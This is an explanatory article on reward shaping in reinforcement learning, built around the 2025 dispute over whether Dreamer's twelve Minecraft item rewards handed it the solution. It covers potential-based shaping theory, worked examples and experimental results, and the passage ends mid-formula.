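# Does hand-designed reward shaping give reinforcement learning agents the solution?

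## Rewarding each step of a task, and the dispute over Minecraft

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, called the reward, and shifts towards behaviour that earns higher rewards. A person usually writes the rule that produces the reward.

On a short task, an agent can simply get one point for winning and nothing for anything else. On a long task, an agent that begins by acting at random may never win, in which case every attempt scores zero and it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore often reward intermediate results too. This is one form of reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to those that define the task in order to speed up learning.

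Critics say that a designer who rewards each step has already worked out the solution and is giving it to the agent. Defenders say that the agent still has most of the problem left to learn. The two sides argued publicly in April 2025, after Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues reported in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025) that their agent, Dreamer, had learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft. Dreamer had received a point for each of twelve items, the last of which was the diamond.

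### How an agent learns from rewards

In *Introduction*, the first chapter of their 2018 textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto stress that nobody tells the agent which actions to take, so it has to find out by trying them. At each small time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action. One step later it receives a reward, which may be zero, and a new state. In Minecraft, the state could be the picture on the screen and a list of what the player is carrying, and an action could be a step forward or a turn to the left. One run through the task is called an episode.

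The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its policy. Learning means changing the policy so that the return goes up, and the return is the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. Sutton and Barto write it, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, as

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where t is the current step and γ, the discount, is a number between 0 and 1. On long tasks the discount matters a great deal. Hafner and colleagues set it at 0.997, which sounds close to 1, but a reward 1,000 steps away then counts for only about 5 percent of its face value. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to reach a diamond. At 20 steps per second that is 24,000 steps, and over such a distance the discount shrinks a reward by a factor of about 10³¹.

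The value function gives the return that the agent can expect from a given state onward if it follows its policy. A state's value can differ from its immediate reward. For example, a player standing deep underground with an iron pickaxe earns nothing at that moment, but the state has a high value because a diamond may be a few blocks away. The environment gives rewards directly, while the agent has to estimate values from experience.

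Learning of this kind has two difficulties, exploration and credit assignment. Exploration means trying actions whose results are unknown, in order to find rewards. Someone who eats at the same decent restaurant every night will never learn whether the one round the corner is better, but finding out may mean eating a few bad dinners. Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions caused a later reward or penalty. Someone who wakes up with a stomach ache faces this problem, because any of yesterday's meals could have caused it.

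### Twelve items on the way to a diamond

Each Minecraft episode starts in a new, randomly generated world and ends when the player dies or after 30 minutes (36,000 steps). Diamonds lie deep underground, and some blocks, including diamond ore, yield nothing unless the player breaks them with a good enough tool. So each tool lets the player collect a new material needed for the next tool.

| Item that earns a reward | What the player needs first |
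|---|---|
| Log | A tree; bare hands are enough |
| Plank | A log |
| Stick | Planks |
| Crafting table | Planks |
| Wooden pickaxe | Planks, sticks and a crafting table |
| Cobblestone | A wooden pickaxe, to break stone |
| Stone pickaxe | Cobblestone, sticks and a crafting table |
| Iron ore | A stone pickaxe |
| Furnace | Cobblestone and a crafting table |
| Iron ingot | Iron ore, a furnace and fuel |
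| Iron pickaxe | Iron ingots, sticks and a crafting table |
| Diamond | An iron pickaxe and a deposit to dig out |

Dreamer received +1 the first time it obtained each item in an episode, and nothing for further copies. It also gained 0.01 for each heart of health it recovered and lost 0.01 for each heart it lost. Hafner and colleagues call this a sparse reward, meaning one that is zero on nearly every step. At most twelve item rewards in up to 36,000 steps fit that description, though papers differ on whether a task with rewarded subgoals still counts as sparse.

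The agent gets no reward for much of the work. The game's recipes require three cobblestones for a stone pickaxe and eight for a furnace, so the agent needs eleven, but it gets a point only for the first. It also gets no reward for placing the crafting table and the furnace, which it must do before it can use them. After making the iron pickaxe, it may have to dig for a long time without reward before it gets a diamond.

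The reward function does not specify the order of the steps. Dreamer would earn the same point for a furnace whether it built one before or after finding iron ore. Any required order comes from the rules of the game, such as the rule that a player cannot get iron ore without a stone pickaxe.

Dreamer did get help from its action interface, the set of actions available to the agent. Ecosyste.ms' *Standardized Minecraft Diamond Environment for Reinforcement Learning*, which contains the environment's public description, lists 25 actions. Some are single commands that craft planks, place a furnace or smelt an iron ingot, so the agent never has to learn to arrange ingredients on a grid with a mouse. One can fairly argue that people gave away part of the solution through this interface, but that argument would hold even if the only reward were for the diamond.

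### How much a reward can give away

Reward designs differ in how much of the designer's knowledge reaches the agent. The least informative is a final-only reward, which the agent receives only when it has finished the whole task. Sutton and Barto recommend this for chess, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position along the way. In Minecraft, it would be a single point for the diamond. A penalty for every time step, which designers often use in mazes, is about as uninformative. It encourages the agent to hurry but doesn't indicate where the exit is.

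An agent receives a subgoal reward when it reaches a named intermediate result. Minecraft researchers usually call this a milestone reward, and the twelve items are the standard example. Designing it takes more human knowledge, because someone has to know that a furnace matters. But the agent still has to get from one reward to the next without any signal in between.

A distance reward nearly eliminates the gaps between rewards, because the agent receives one for each step that brings it closer to a target. Researchers have taught robots to walk by rewarding them at every time step in proportion to their forward motion. A designer could likewise reward a Minecraft agent for each metre it descends towards the depth where diamonds lie, and the agent would learn almost immediately whether it was heading the right way.

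A score for every state is at the top of the ranking, and if the scores are good enough, they amount to a solution. Sutton and Barto explain value with golf, where each spot on the course has a value of minus the number of strokes still needed from there. A player who knows the best achievable value for every spot can choose the shot that lands on the highest value without planning ahead. An agent with such scores for Minecraft would only have to compare the outcomes of single actions, and the critics would be entirely right. Twelve rewards, one for each of twelve items, give an agent much less guidance.

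### The agent cannot read the list

A person could read the twelve items in order as a plan, but the agent does not read them. *Recent Trends in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a 2023 survey, describes the common assumption in the field that the agent does not know its reward function and can only query it about its current situation. Dreamer has to learn to predict rewards from its own experience, and its designers set the predictor's output to zero at the start of training. An untrained Dreamer therefore predicts the same reward for a diamond as for a patch of grass. It has to obtain an item before it can learn that the item is rewarded.

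Designers conventionally hide the reward function from the agent, but they don't have to. In *Reward Machines*, Toro Icarte (2020) pointed out that people usually have to program the function anyway and could show the agent the code. He proposed a format that exposes the function's structure, and in his experiments agents that exploited it needed less experience to learn. That result would be odd if ordinary agents already had the designer's list of rewarded steps. Sutton and Barto write, however, that agents often know quite a bit about how their rewards arise, and that a problem can be hard even with complete knowledge of it, just as someone can understand how a Rubik's cube works and still be unable to solve it.

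The first item on the list, a log, shows how little a subgoal reward specifies. The agent receives the reward when wood enters the player's inventory. A programming tutorial, *Create a Bot to Find Diamonds in Minecraft* (2022), describes chopping a tree as going forward to the trunk, attacking it, tilting the camera up or down, and jumping to get the last piece of wood. The reward specifies none of these actions. In the unmodified game, the player must also hold down the attack button for hundreds of steps in a row. Hafner and colleagues calculate that an agent choosing at random among 25 actions would break a wood block directly in front of it with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁶⁰, so they made blocks break faster. Without that change, an agent starting from random behaviour would in practice never have collected the reward for a log, even though it was available in every episode.

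The gaps between later rewards can also be long. OpenAI, which trained a different Minecraft agent on videos of human play, estimates that a proficient player with an ordinary mouse and keyboard takes about 50 seconds, or 1,000 actions, to chop logs, turn them into planks and build a crafting table. The twelve-item list gives rewards at three points in that sequence.

A subgoal reward, then, helps an agent by marking when it has reached a subgoal, though it doesn't show the way there. An agent that makes a wooden pickaxe by chance will try to repeat whatever it did if the pickaxe earns a point, but has no reason to make another if only the final goal is rewarded. Once it makes wooden pickaxes routinely, its random trials begin next to stone it can mine instead of in front of a tree.

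### The dispute of April 2025

Nature published the Dreamer paper on 2 April 2025 along with a news report, which Scientific American reprinted as *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft*. The report said Dreamer collected its diamonds "without being shown how to play". The headline of Slashdot's *AI Masters Minecraft* made the broader claim that the program had found diamonds "without being taught". Semafor's *Google AI masters Minecraft* (2025) used the phrase "without being taught the rules".

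These phrases make different claims. Nobody showed Dreamer a recording of play or gave it the recipes, so the first and the last are reasonably accurate. The unqualified "without being taught" is more open to dispute. The paper's wording is narrower. It describes Dreamer as the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch "without human data or curricula". A curriculum is a series of training tasks that someone arranges for the learner, typically from easy to hard. Both the paper and the news report disclosed the twelve rewards, and the reporter explained that these rewards prompted Dreamer to choose actions more likely to lead to a diamond.

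Two days later the story reached Hacker News, a discussion site, where the thread *DeepMind program finds diamonds in Minecraft without being taught* (2025) drew 169 comments. The bluntest critic, a user called 827a, wrote that anyone who codes a reward for each necessary step is "teaching the AI how to do it", and that there was no other way to look at it. 827a called the claim about human data and curricula academic malpractice, but acknowledged that the paper disclosed the rewards and admitted to not having finished reading it. Another user, ks1723, made the point more mildly. Hafner had told Nature's reporter that Dreamer could improve "without a human having to tell it exactly what to do". ks1723 considered the word "exactly" crucial, because the model was implicitly told what to do through the reward function.

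Danijar Hafner, the paper's first author, joined the thread. He made his main statement in reply to a third user, who wrongly believed that Dreamer had watched an explanatory video. Hafner wrote that Dreamer had learned only by interacting with the game, and that with a reward of +1 for each of the 12 items "there is a lot it needs to discover by itself". His point about the reward also serves as a defence against 827a's criticism.

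Another commenter, wongarsu, replied to ks1723 that people also get rewarded for these steps when they learn the game. wongarsu does not say what the reward is, and the comparison is loose, since a human beginner already knows what a tree is and what an axe does. Other recollections in the thread support the defence better. One user remembered that in the alpha version of Minecraft, an early test release, nobody knew how to make a pickaxe, and that players took the program's code apart and posted guides. Another had clicked on the same tree for a minute before looking up the answer. A written guide gives a beginner the method itself, which is far more help than a point for completing a step.

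The critics could have found better support than they cited in Sutton and Barto, who advise designers to use the reward to communicate what they want achieved, never how, and warn against rewarding a chess program for subgoals such as capturing pieces. By that standard, the diamond task shouldn't give a point for a furnace, because nobody running the task wants a furnace for its own sake. But Sutton and Barto worry that the agent will achieve the subgoals and miss the goal, for example by taking pieces and losing the game, not that the rewards will make the task too easy. That danger is smaller in Minecraft, since each item is rewarded only once and the later tools require the earlier ones.

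Subgoal rewards do favour the route that the designer had in mind, whether or not a better one exists. For example, a user named lupusreal remarked that a player in a hurry would sail to a shipwreck and dig up a treasure chest, with no need for an iron pickaxe. The version of the game that Hafner's team used predates those chests.

Much of the dispute comes from the word "teaching", which can cover several kinds of help. The twelve rewards plainly reflect a human judgement about which items matter, but it is less clear how much that judgement helps, or whether an agent could find useful subgoals without it. It is also unclear whether the rewards supply the order of the steps, or whether the agent learns the order from the game by finding out what it can and cannot make. The same question applies to the walking, chopping and digging needed between rewards. Finally, each reward comes soon after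 the actions that earned it, and it is an open question how much of the credit assignment problem this timing solves.

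## What a shaped reward tells the learner in theory

The best-known failure of reward shaping comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to learn to balance a simulated bicycle and steer it to a goal at the same time. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away. Although they knew what the solution was, their reward led the agent to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned rewards on the side of each circle where it approached the goal and received no penalty on the side where it moved away. They admitted that their reward function had rewarded this behaviour, in a passage that appears in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

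Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Every move costs 1 point, except the move into the goal, which earns 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal, except the last one. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still costs 1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. It can repeat this indefinitely, and without discounting, a little over a hundred round trips earn more than going straight to the goal.

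Discounting limits how much reward an agent can collect by repeating a loop, but that limit may still be higher than the reward for completing the task. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tested a bonus for every step that brought an agent closer to the exit of a small grid, with no penalty for steps away from it. The agent needs six actions, including turns, to move to the next square and back. With a discount of 0.99, repeating those six actions forever is worth about 2.0 points, while reaching the exit gives at most 1 point. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus on two kinds of grid learned the task. In testing, they looped in almost every episode.

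### A bonus that cancels out

One fix is to deduct as many points for moving away as the agent gets for moving closer. In Klassen's row, the agent would then lose an extra 3 points for a step back, and it would lose 2 points in total on a round trip, the same as without the shaping reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this idea into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a score, Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

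F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of whatever the task itself gives, where γ is the discount. The potential could be a measure of closeness to the goal or the number of tools the player owns. Ng and his colleagues proved that adding F leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever scores the designer picks. This is potential-based shaping.

The proof consists of adding up the extra rewards. Take an agent that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Its extra rewards, discounted in the usual way, come to

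[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The first step adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The same happens with s₂ and each later intermediate state, so the sum telescopes and only its two ends remain. After T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), whatever path the agent took. If the episode never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. If the episode does end, the designer has to remove that term by setting the potential of every final state to zero. The remaining term, −Φ(s₀), depends only on where the agent started, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

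The rule about final states is easy to overlook. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. Without this rule, an agent that ended the episode in a high-potential state would keep that potential as reward, because no later step would subtract it. Stopping there could then earn more reward than finishing the task.

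Under the theorem, single steps on a loop may earn a positive extra reward, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. People sometimes say that every step earns nothing, but the theorem does not imply this. No agent can raise its total return by going round the loop, though, and that is enough to stop the bicycle from circling.

Ng and his colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, potential-based shaping is the only kind that is safe in every environment. Any other bonus will change the best policy in some environment, though it may be harmless in the designer's own. Bahrpeyma notes that readers sometimes take this to mean that all useful shaping has to be potential-based, which is a much stronger claim than Ng and his colleagues proved. A designer who uses a different bonus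 needs to know something about the environment to be sure that it does no damage.

### Shaping as a set of starting guesses

A potential gives the agent information without giving it a new goal. Eric Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) shows that the agent could get the same information through its initial Q-values.

His proof concerns Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps a table of Q-values. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the agent compares its old estimate with the reward r it has just received plus the discounted value of the state it has reached:

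error = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state. It then moves the old estimate part of the way towards the new one. Before the first step the agent has no experience to go on, and programmers often fill the table with zeros.

Wiewiora compared two learners that go through the same experiences. The first starts with a table of zeros and receives potential-based shaping rewards. The second receives only the task's own rewards, but its table starts with Φ(s) as the entry for every action in state s. The shaping reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the first learner's error. The same two terms appear in the second learner's error, because its value for the new state includes Φ(s′), which is discounted by γ, and its old estimate, which is subtracted, includes Φ(s). The errors are therefore equal, and both learners change their tables by the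 same amount. The tables still differ by exactly Φ(s), so the same argument applies at every later step.

Throughout learning, the two tables differ within any one state by the same number for every action, so the same action looks best in both. An agent that chooses by comparing the Q-values of its available actions will therefore behave the same way whether the designer shapes its reward or fills in its table. This holds for the common rule of usually taking the best-looking action and occasionally a random one. Wiewiora suggests that designers who use tables fill in the potentials at the start and leave the reward alone.

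This equivalence gives a precise meaning to the claim that shaping supplies prior knowledge. A designer who shapes a reward with Φ gives the agent a first guess about how good each state is, which the agent then corrects from experience. How much of the solution the agent receives depends on how good the guess is. Wiewiora writes that his result extends to several related learning methods, but Bahrpeyma warns against assuming it for neural networks or for arbitrary learning rules. For a large neural agent such as Dreamer, the equivalence is a way to think about shaping but has not been proven.

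### From a perfect guess to an empty one

A small example shows how much information a potential can contain. An agent stands in a row of positions and can step towards a goal or away from it. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, all other steps earn 0, and the discount is 0.9. The best achievable return is 1 from the position next to the goal, 0.9 from two steps away, 0.81 from three steps away, and so on. Suppose the designer uses these optimal values as the potential.

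| Steps from the goal | Potential | Reward for a step towards the goal | Reward for a step back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 1 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.190 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.154 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.729 = 0 | 0.9 × 0.656 − 0.729 = −0.139 |

Every correct step earns exactly zero, including the last, where the point for reaching the goal cancels the loss of the potential. Every step back earns less than zero. An agent that maximized only its next reward would therefore go straight to the goal. It only has to try the actions in each position and see which one earns zero, so it never has to work out which of its earlier steps deserve credit. The designer had to solve the task to write down the potential, and the agent receives that solution through the reward.

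Suppose the potential is 1 in every position except the goal. Any move between two such positions then earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, so the reward cannot help the agent choose a direction. By Wiewiora's equivalence, this is the same as starting the agent with the guess that every position is worth 1. This guess contains no knowledge of the task, but high starting guesses can make an agent explore more, because each action it tries turns out worse than expected and it moves on to ones it hasn't tried.

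Real potentials lie between these extremes. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested two of them on a 9-by-9 grid divided by a line of lava with a single opening. Their agents could see only a small patch of the grid. One potential used the straight-line distance to the exit, and the other used the length of the shortest walkable path, which a search algorithm computed from the full map. Both satisfy the theorem. The researchers scored each agent from 0 to 1 by its success rate over all of training. With a 5-by-5 view, agents without shaping averaged 0.44, agents with the straight-line potential 0.45, and agents with the path potential 0.79. Unshaped agents failed mostly because they never found the opening, and the path potential leads through it.

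The shaping that worked came from a program that had already solved the maze. Shaping based on straight-line distance, which can be calculated without knowing where the opening is, made no measurable difference. One small grid can't establish a general rule, and the two distances would be much the same in an open field. But the comparison fits Wiewiora's account, since both groups of agents received rewards in the same form and differed only in the quality of the guess.

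A potential can also represent subgoals. The 1999 paper included a grid in which the agent has to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. According to Klassen's slides, one of the potentials was

Φ(s) = −((5 − n − 0.5) / 5) × t,

where n is the number of subgoals already achieved and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. If t is 20, the potential starts at −18 and rises by 4 with each flag. This grid has no discounting, so the agent gets 4 extra points at each flag and nothing extra in between. From one flag to the next, the potential is as uninformative as the constant one. It contains the knowledge that picking up a flag is progress, but not where the next flag is or how to get there.

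### Bonuses that the agent keeps

Dreamer's twelve rewards look much like the points for the flags, but the reward function never subtracts them later. A player who collects a log, makes planks and then dies keeps both points. The extra rewards therefore don't cancel, and the theorem does not cover them.

Another small example shows how a bonus can make a worse route the best policy. The goal is worth 1 point, the discount is again 0.9, and the direct route takes five steps. A second route takes ten steps, but on the third step the agent picks up an object for which the designer gives a one-off bonus of 1 point. On the goal reward alone, the direct route is better, with a return of 0.9⁴ = 0.656 against 0.9⁹ = 0.387. The bonus raises the longer route's return to 0.81 + 0.387, or about 1.2, which makes it the best policy.

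If holding the object had a potential of 1, the agent would still get 0.9 for picking it up. But it would lose 0.1 on each of the next six steps and a full point on reaching the goal, where the potential must return to zero. Discounted to the start of the episode, these gains and losses add up to zero, so the direct route remains the best.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, make the same distinction about reward functions written by a language model. They observe that most shaping in practice gives bonuses for subgoals, such as 0.2 points for picking up a key. Giving the bonus only once prevents the agent from collecting it repeatedly, as the bicycle agent did, but the bonus can still change which course of action the agent prefers, so it comes with no guarantee.

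In Minecraft, a detour like the one above cannot arise if every route to a diamond passes through the other eleven items, because the agent then has no shortcut to miss. A designer needs this kind of knowledge about the environment when using a bonus that isn't potential-based. The shipwreck chest from the Hacker News thread would break the assumption about routes, because a player who went straight there would give up the points for most of the tools.

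Even without a shortcut, the bonuses change how policies compare. The diamond is one of twelve equal rewards, so it makes up one twelfth of the maximum item reward, and discounting reduces its share further because it comes last. A policy that takes risks might get all twelve items in a fifth of its episodes and die with eight items in the rest. It would average 8.8 points, ignoring discounting and the small health rewards. A policy that makes the iron pickaxe every time and then stands still would earn 11. The twelve-item reward ranks the second policy higher, although it never finds a diamond, while a reward for the diamond alone would rank the first one higher.

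The best policy may well be the same under both rewards. An agent that owns an iron pickaxe can earn little more except by digging for the diamond, so it has little reason to stand still. But agents in training are rarely close to the best policy, and until they are, the reward pushes them towards collecting many items reliably. The twelve rewards therefore hint at how to find a diamond, but they also define a somewhat different task, which is to collect as many of the twelve items as possible, as soon as possible.

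To keep the diamond as the only real objective, a designer could instead use the potential form, with the number of other items obtained so far in the episode as the potential. With Dreamer's discount of 0.997, each new item would earn almost a full point. The agent would lose 0.003 points per step for every item already obtained, and it would give back the whole score when it died or ran out of time. Bahrpeyma also describes a more flexible method by Forbes and colleagues, which lets the agent give back a bonus at any later point, as long as it has given back the full amount, adjusted for discounting, by the end of the episode.

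### Safe shaping can still slow learning down

All of these results concern which policies are best. Bahrpeyma separates that question from whether the agent finds a good policy sooner, and concludes that theory has much less to offer on the second. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a potential-based reward with a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily, for instance by drawing the agent away from parts of the environment that it needs to explore. The best policy does not change, but the agent may not find it in a reasonable time.

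This is unsurprising given Wiewiora's equivalence, because a bad potential amounts to bad starting values, which the agent needs experience to correct. He cites earlier work on tasks where an agent must reach a goal as quickly as possible. The time before it first finds the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if all the starting values are too low, but it grows only polynomially if they are too high and the environment has no randomness.

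A perfect potential doesn't guarantee fast learning either. Müller and Kudenko gave a Q-learning agent the optimal values as its potential, as in the row of positions above, so the reward contained the whole solution for crossing a 25-by-25 grid. When the Q-values started at zero, the agent learned quickly, but its performance took much longer to settle because actions it had never tried looked as good as the correct ones. Starting the Q-values 0.01 away from zero solved that problem. But when they started at 1 or at −1, the agent still hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps. An agent that starts at 1 has to try every action, possibly many times, before the correct one stands out, while one that starts at −1 can get stuck on whichever poor action it tried first.

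Müller and Kudenko then studied the effect of adding the same number to the potential of every state that doesn't end the episode. In theory this doesn't matter, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. They tested it with DQN, a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network, on tasks including Mountain Car. In that task, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to escape a valley, and it loses 1 point per step until it reaches the top. They used the car's speed as the potential. Of the shifts they tried, the agent solved the task reliably only with no shift and with a reduction of 100, which gave the best results. With a discount of 0.99, lowering every potential by 100 adds 1 point to each step before the last, which cancels the time penalty.

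The same kind of shift did serious harm in their other task, Cart Pole, where the agent earns a point for every step on which it keeps a pole upright. Agents learned faster with shaping than without it when the researchers left the potential alone or raised it, but hardly learned to balance at all when the researchers lowered it. A lower potential raises the reward for the step that ends an episode, because the potential has to return to zero there. The extra reward can go to reaching the top of the hill in Mountain Car, but in Cart Pole it can go to letting the pole fall.

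The lava grid produced a similar effect. The potentials there were negative, and stepping into lava ended the episode, which raised the agent's potential to zero and earned it a reward. Halfway along the route, the straight-line potential gave about 0.5 for stepping into the lava and only about 0.12 for the best step towards the exit. These differences cancel out over a whole episode, and lava is never the best choice, but an agent at the start of training has not yet learned this. In the first 500,000 steps with the 5-by-5 view, agents with the straight-line potential died in 58 percent of episodes, those with the path potential in 43 percent, and those without shaping in 19 percent.

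Khabibullaev and Dandekar also had a failure they couldn't explain. On an easier grid with a wall instead of lava, three of ten agents with the path potential and the small view went in loops and never learned, while all ten unshaped agents succeeded. They suspected the cause was the small reward that their negative potential gave the agent at every step, even for standing still. When they shifted the potential to turn that reward into a penalty, two of ten agents still failed.

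Larger systems don't necessarily benefit more. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid robot to run and compared ordinary shaping bonuses with the same bonuses in potential form. The potential form made learning only marginally faster, but the results depended less on the size of the bonuses, so the bonuses needed less tuning. The researchers left the discount out of the shaping formula because training was unstable with it, and acknowledged that this technically gives up the guarantee.

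Theorists have made some progress in explaining how reward affects learning speed. In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) proposed a measure called the reward horizon, roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback on the first of them. When reward comes only at the end, the horizon can be as long as the whole task. With the perfect potential in the row of positions, it is one, because the agent learns immediately whether each step was right. Laud and DeJong regard shaping as a way of using prior knowledge to shorten the horizon. To show why that matters, they designed a simple learning algorithm. The experience it needs grows exponentially with the horizon but doesn't depend on the number of states in the environment.

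## How much search and credit assignment subgoal rewards remove

A combination lock shows where this exponential growth comes from. At each of 12 steps the agent chooses one of four actions, and the lock opens only if all 12 are correct. There are 4¹² = 16,777,216 possible sequences. If the agent is rewarded only for opening the lock, an attempt with 11 correct actions gets the same zero reward as one with none, so the agent can't tell whether it is getting closer. If it guesses at random, it needs about 16.8 million attempts on average.

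Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proved that this is about as hard as a task of that size can get if nothing in the task is random. For a task with T steps and A actions, some algorithm has at least an even chance of finding the best policy within T × Aᵀ/2 steps. They also proved that for every algorithm there is a task on which it needs almost that many. For the lock, the formula gives about 100 million steps.

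Now suppose the agent also gets a reward after every third correct action. It needs about 64 attempts to find the first three actions. It can then repeat those three and search for the next three, which takes about another 64. The code has four groups of three, so finding all of it takes about 4 × 4³ = 256 attempts.

| Correct actions after which the agent gets a reward | Gaps | Attempts needed |
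|---|---|---|
| 12th only | 12 | 16,777,216 |
| 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 12th | 1, 1, 1, 9 | 4 + 4 + 4 + 262,144 = 262,156 |
| 3rd, 6th, 9th and 12th | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 4 × 64 = 256 |
| Every one | 1 each | 12 × 4 = 48 |

The two middle designs both have four rewards, but the uneven one takes about a thousand times as many attempts, nearly all of them in the nine-step gap. Adding a reward after the seventh correct action would split that gap into four and five steps and cut the total to 1,292 attempts. The same reasoning suggests that the difficulty of Minecraft depends more on the longest stretch between rewards than on how many items earn one. That stretch could be the digging after the iron pickaxe.

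Both sides of the Minecraft dispute could use the lock as an example. The designer gives the agent none of the 12 actions, so the agent has to find them all by trial. Yet rewards at every third step let it skip more than 99.99 percent of the search. To set those rewards, the designer only has to recognize when a stage is complete, and doesn't need to know which actions complete it.

### Repeating the earlier stages

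These totals assume that the agent keeps what it has learned. An agent that forgot each stage after completing it would have to guess all 12 actions on every attempt, and the subgoal rewards would not shorten its search.

Real agents are somewhere in between. Suppose a task has 12 stages, like the 12 items in Minecraft, and the agent completes each one 90 percent of the time. If failures are independent, it finishes the whole task in 0.9¹², or 28 percent, of its episodes. It reaches the last stage in 31 percent, so it needs about three times as many episodes to practice that stage as often as an agent that never fails earlier. To finish the task in 90 percent of its episodes, it would have to complete each stage more than 99 percent of the time.

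Exploration makes an agent less reliable at the stages it has already learned. Suppose an agent has learned the first nine actions of the lock but still explores by acting at random a tenth of the time. Three in four random actions are wrong, so about half of its attempts fail before it reaches the part it hasn't learned. It would do better to explore only from the tenth step on, but a simple exploration rule applies the same rate of random actions to familiar and unfamiliar stages.

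### Two savings that begin at different times

Subgoal rewards make exploration and credit assignment easier, but until the agent first reaches a subgoal, it searches as blindly as it would with only a final reward. If the nine-step gap came first in the lock, the agent would need about 262,000 attempts to get its first reward, and the closely spaced rewards after the gap wouldn't help until then. Dreamer had the same problem with its first log, which is why its designers made blocks break faster. Once an agent can reliably return to a subgoal, its random trials start from there, closer to the next reward.

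Credit assignment gets easier from the first reward onwards. When a reward follows every third action, the agent only has to consider the three actions since the last reward, instead of the 12 it would have to consider if the only reward came at the end.

How many attempts subgoal rewards save depends on how the agent learns. An agent that stores the whole winning sequence can repeat it. Simple Q-learning passes value back one step at a time, so the first time the agent opens the lock, only the Q-value of the final action rises. To raise the value of the 11th action, the agent has to reach the last step again, which takes 4¹¹ attempts on average if it guesses wherever it has learned nothing. The action before that takes another 4¹⁰, and so on. Learning the whole sequence therefore takes an average of 4¹² + 4¹¹ + … + 4 = 22,369,620 attempts, a third more than opening the lock once. With a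 reward at every third step, each stage takes 64 + 16 + 4 = 84 attempts, or 336 for the whole lock. In both designs, about three quarters of the attempts go into finding the reward and one quarter into credit assignment.

In other tasks the agent earns some reward from the beginning, and its main difficulty is working out which actions were good. Laud and DeJong tested such a case with a simulated two-legged walker that took about 30 actions per episode. They used a shaping reward they already knew to work well and varied how long the agent had to wait for it. Some agents received it after every action, while others received the average for the last five or fifteen actions. Agents with immediate feedback took 1,400 episodes to first average 11 metres. Those that waited five actions took 2,700, those that waited fifteen took 4,500, and agents without shaping took 7,000.

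The delayed rewards came from the same measurements of the walker's movement, so the designers had supplied just as much knowledge about walking. Averaging gives equal credit to a good step and a bad one in the same interval, but that is a credit assignment problem too. The experiment also illustrates the reward horizon. In a task without chance, Laud and DeJong's algorithm compares up to Aᴴ courses of action from each state, where H is the reward horizon. For a lock with rewards at every third step, that is 4³ = 64.

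### From the distance to the goal to the longest gap

Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*, calculated how much computation subgoal rewards save a planner that already has a complete model of its task. This planner doesn't need to explore, so the calculation covers only the work of passing rewards back to earlier states.

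Their main results concern one-way subgoals, which are rewarding states that the agent can visit at most once per episode. Eating a food pellet in the video game Pac-Man is a one-way subgoal because the pellet doesn't come back. Picking up a key that the agent can't drop is another. An ordinary square in a maze doesn't qualify, since the agent can leave it and return. Dreamer's rewards fit this definition well because only the first copy of each item earns a reward.

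The planner starts with a value of zero for every state and improves its values in sweeps. Each sweep updates all states at once, using the rule

Vₖ₊₁(s) = max [r + γVₖ(s′)],

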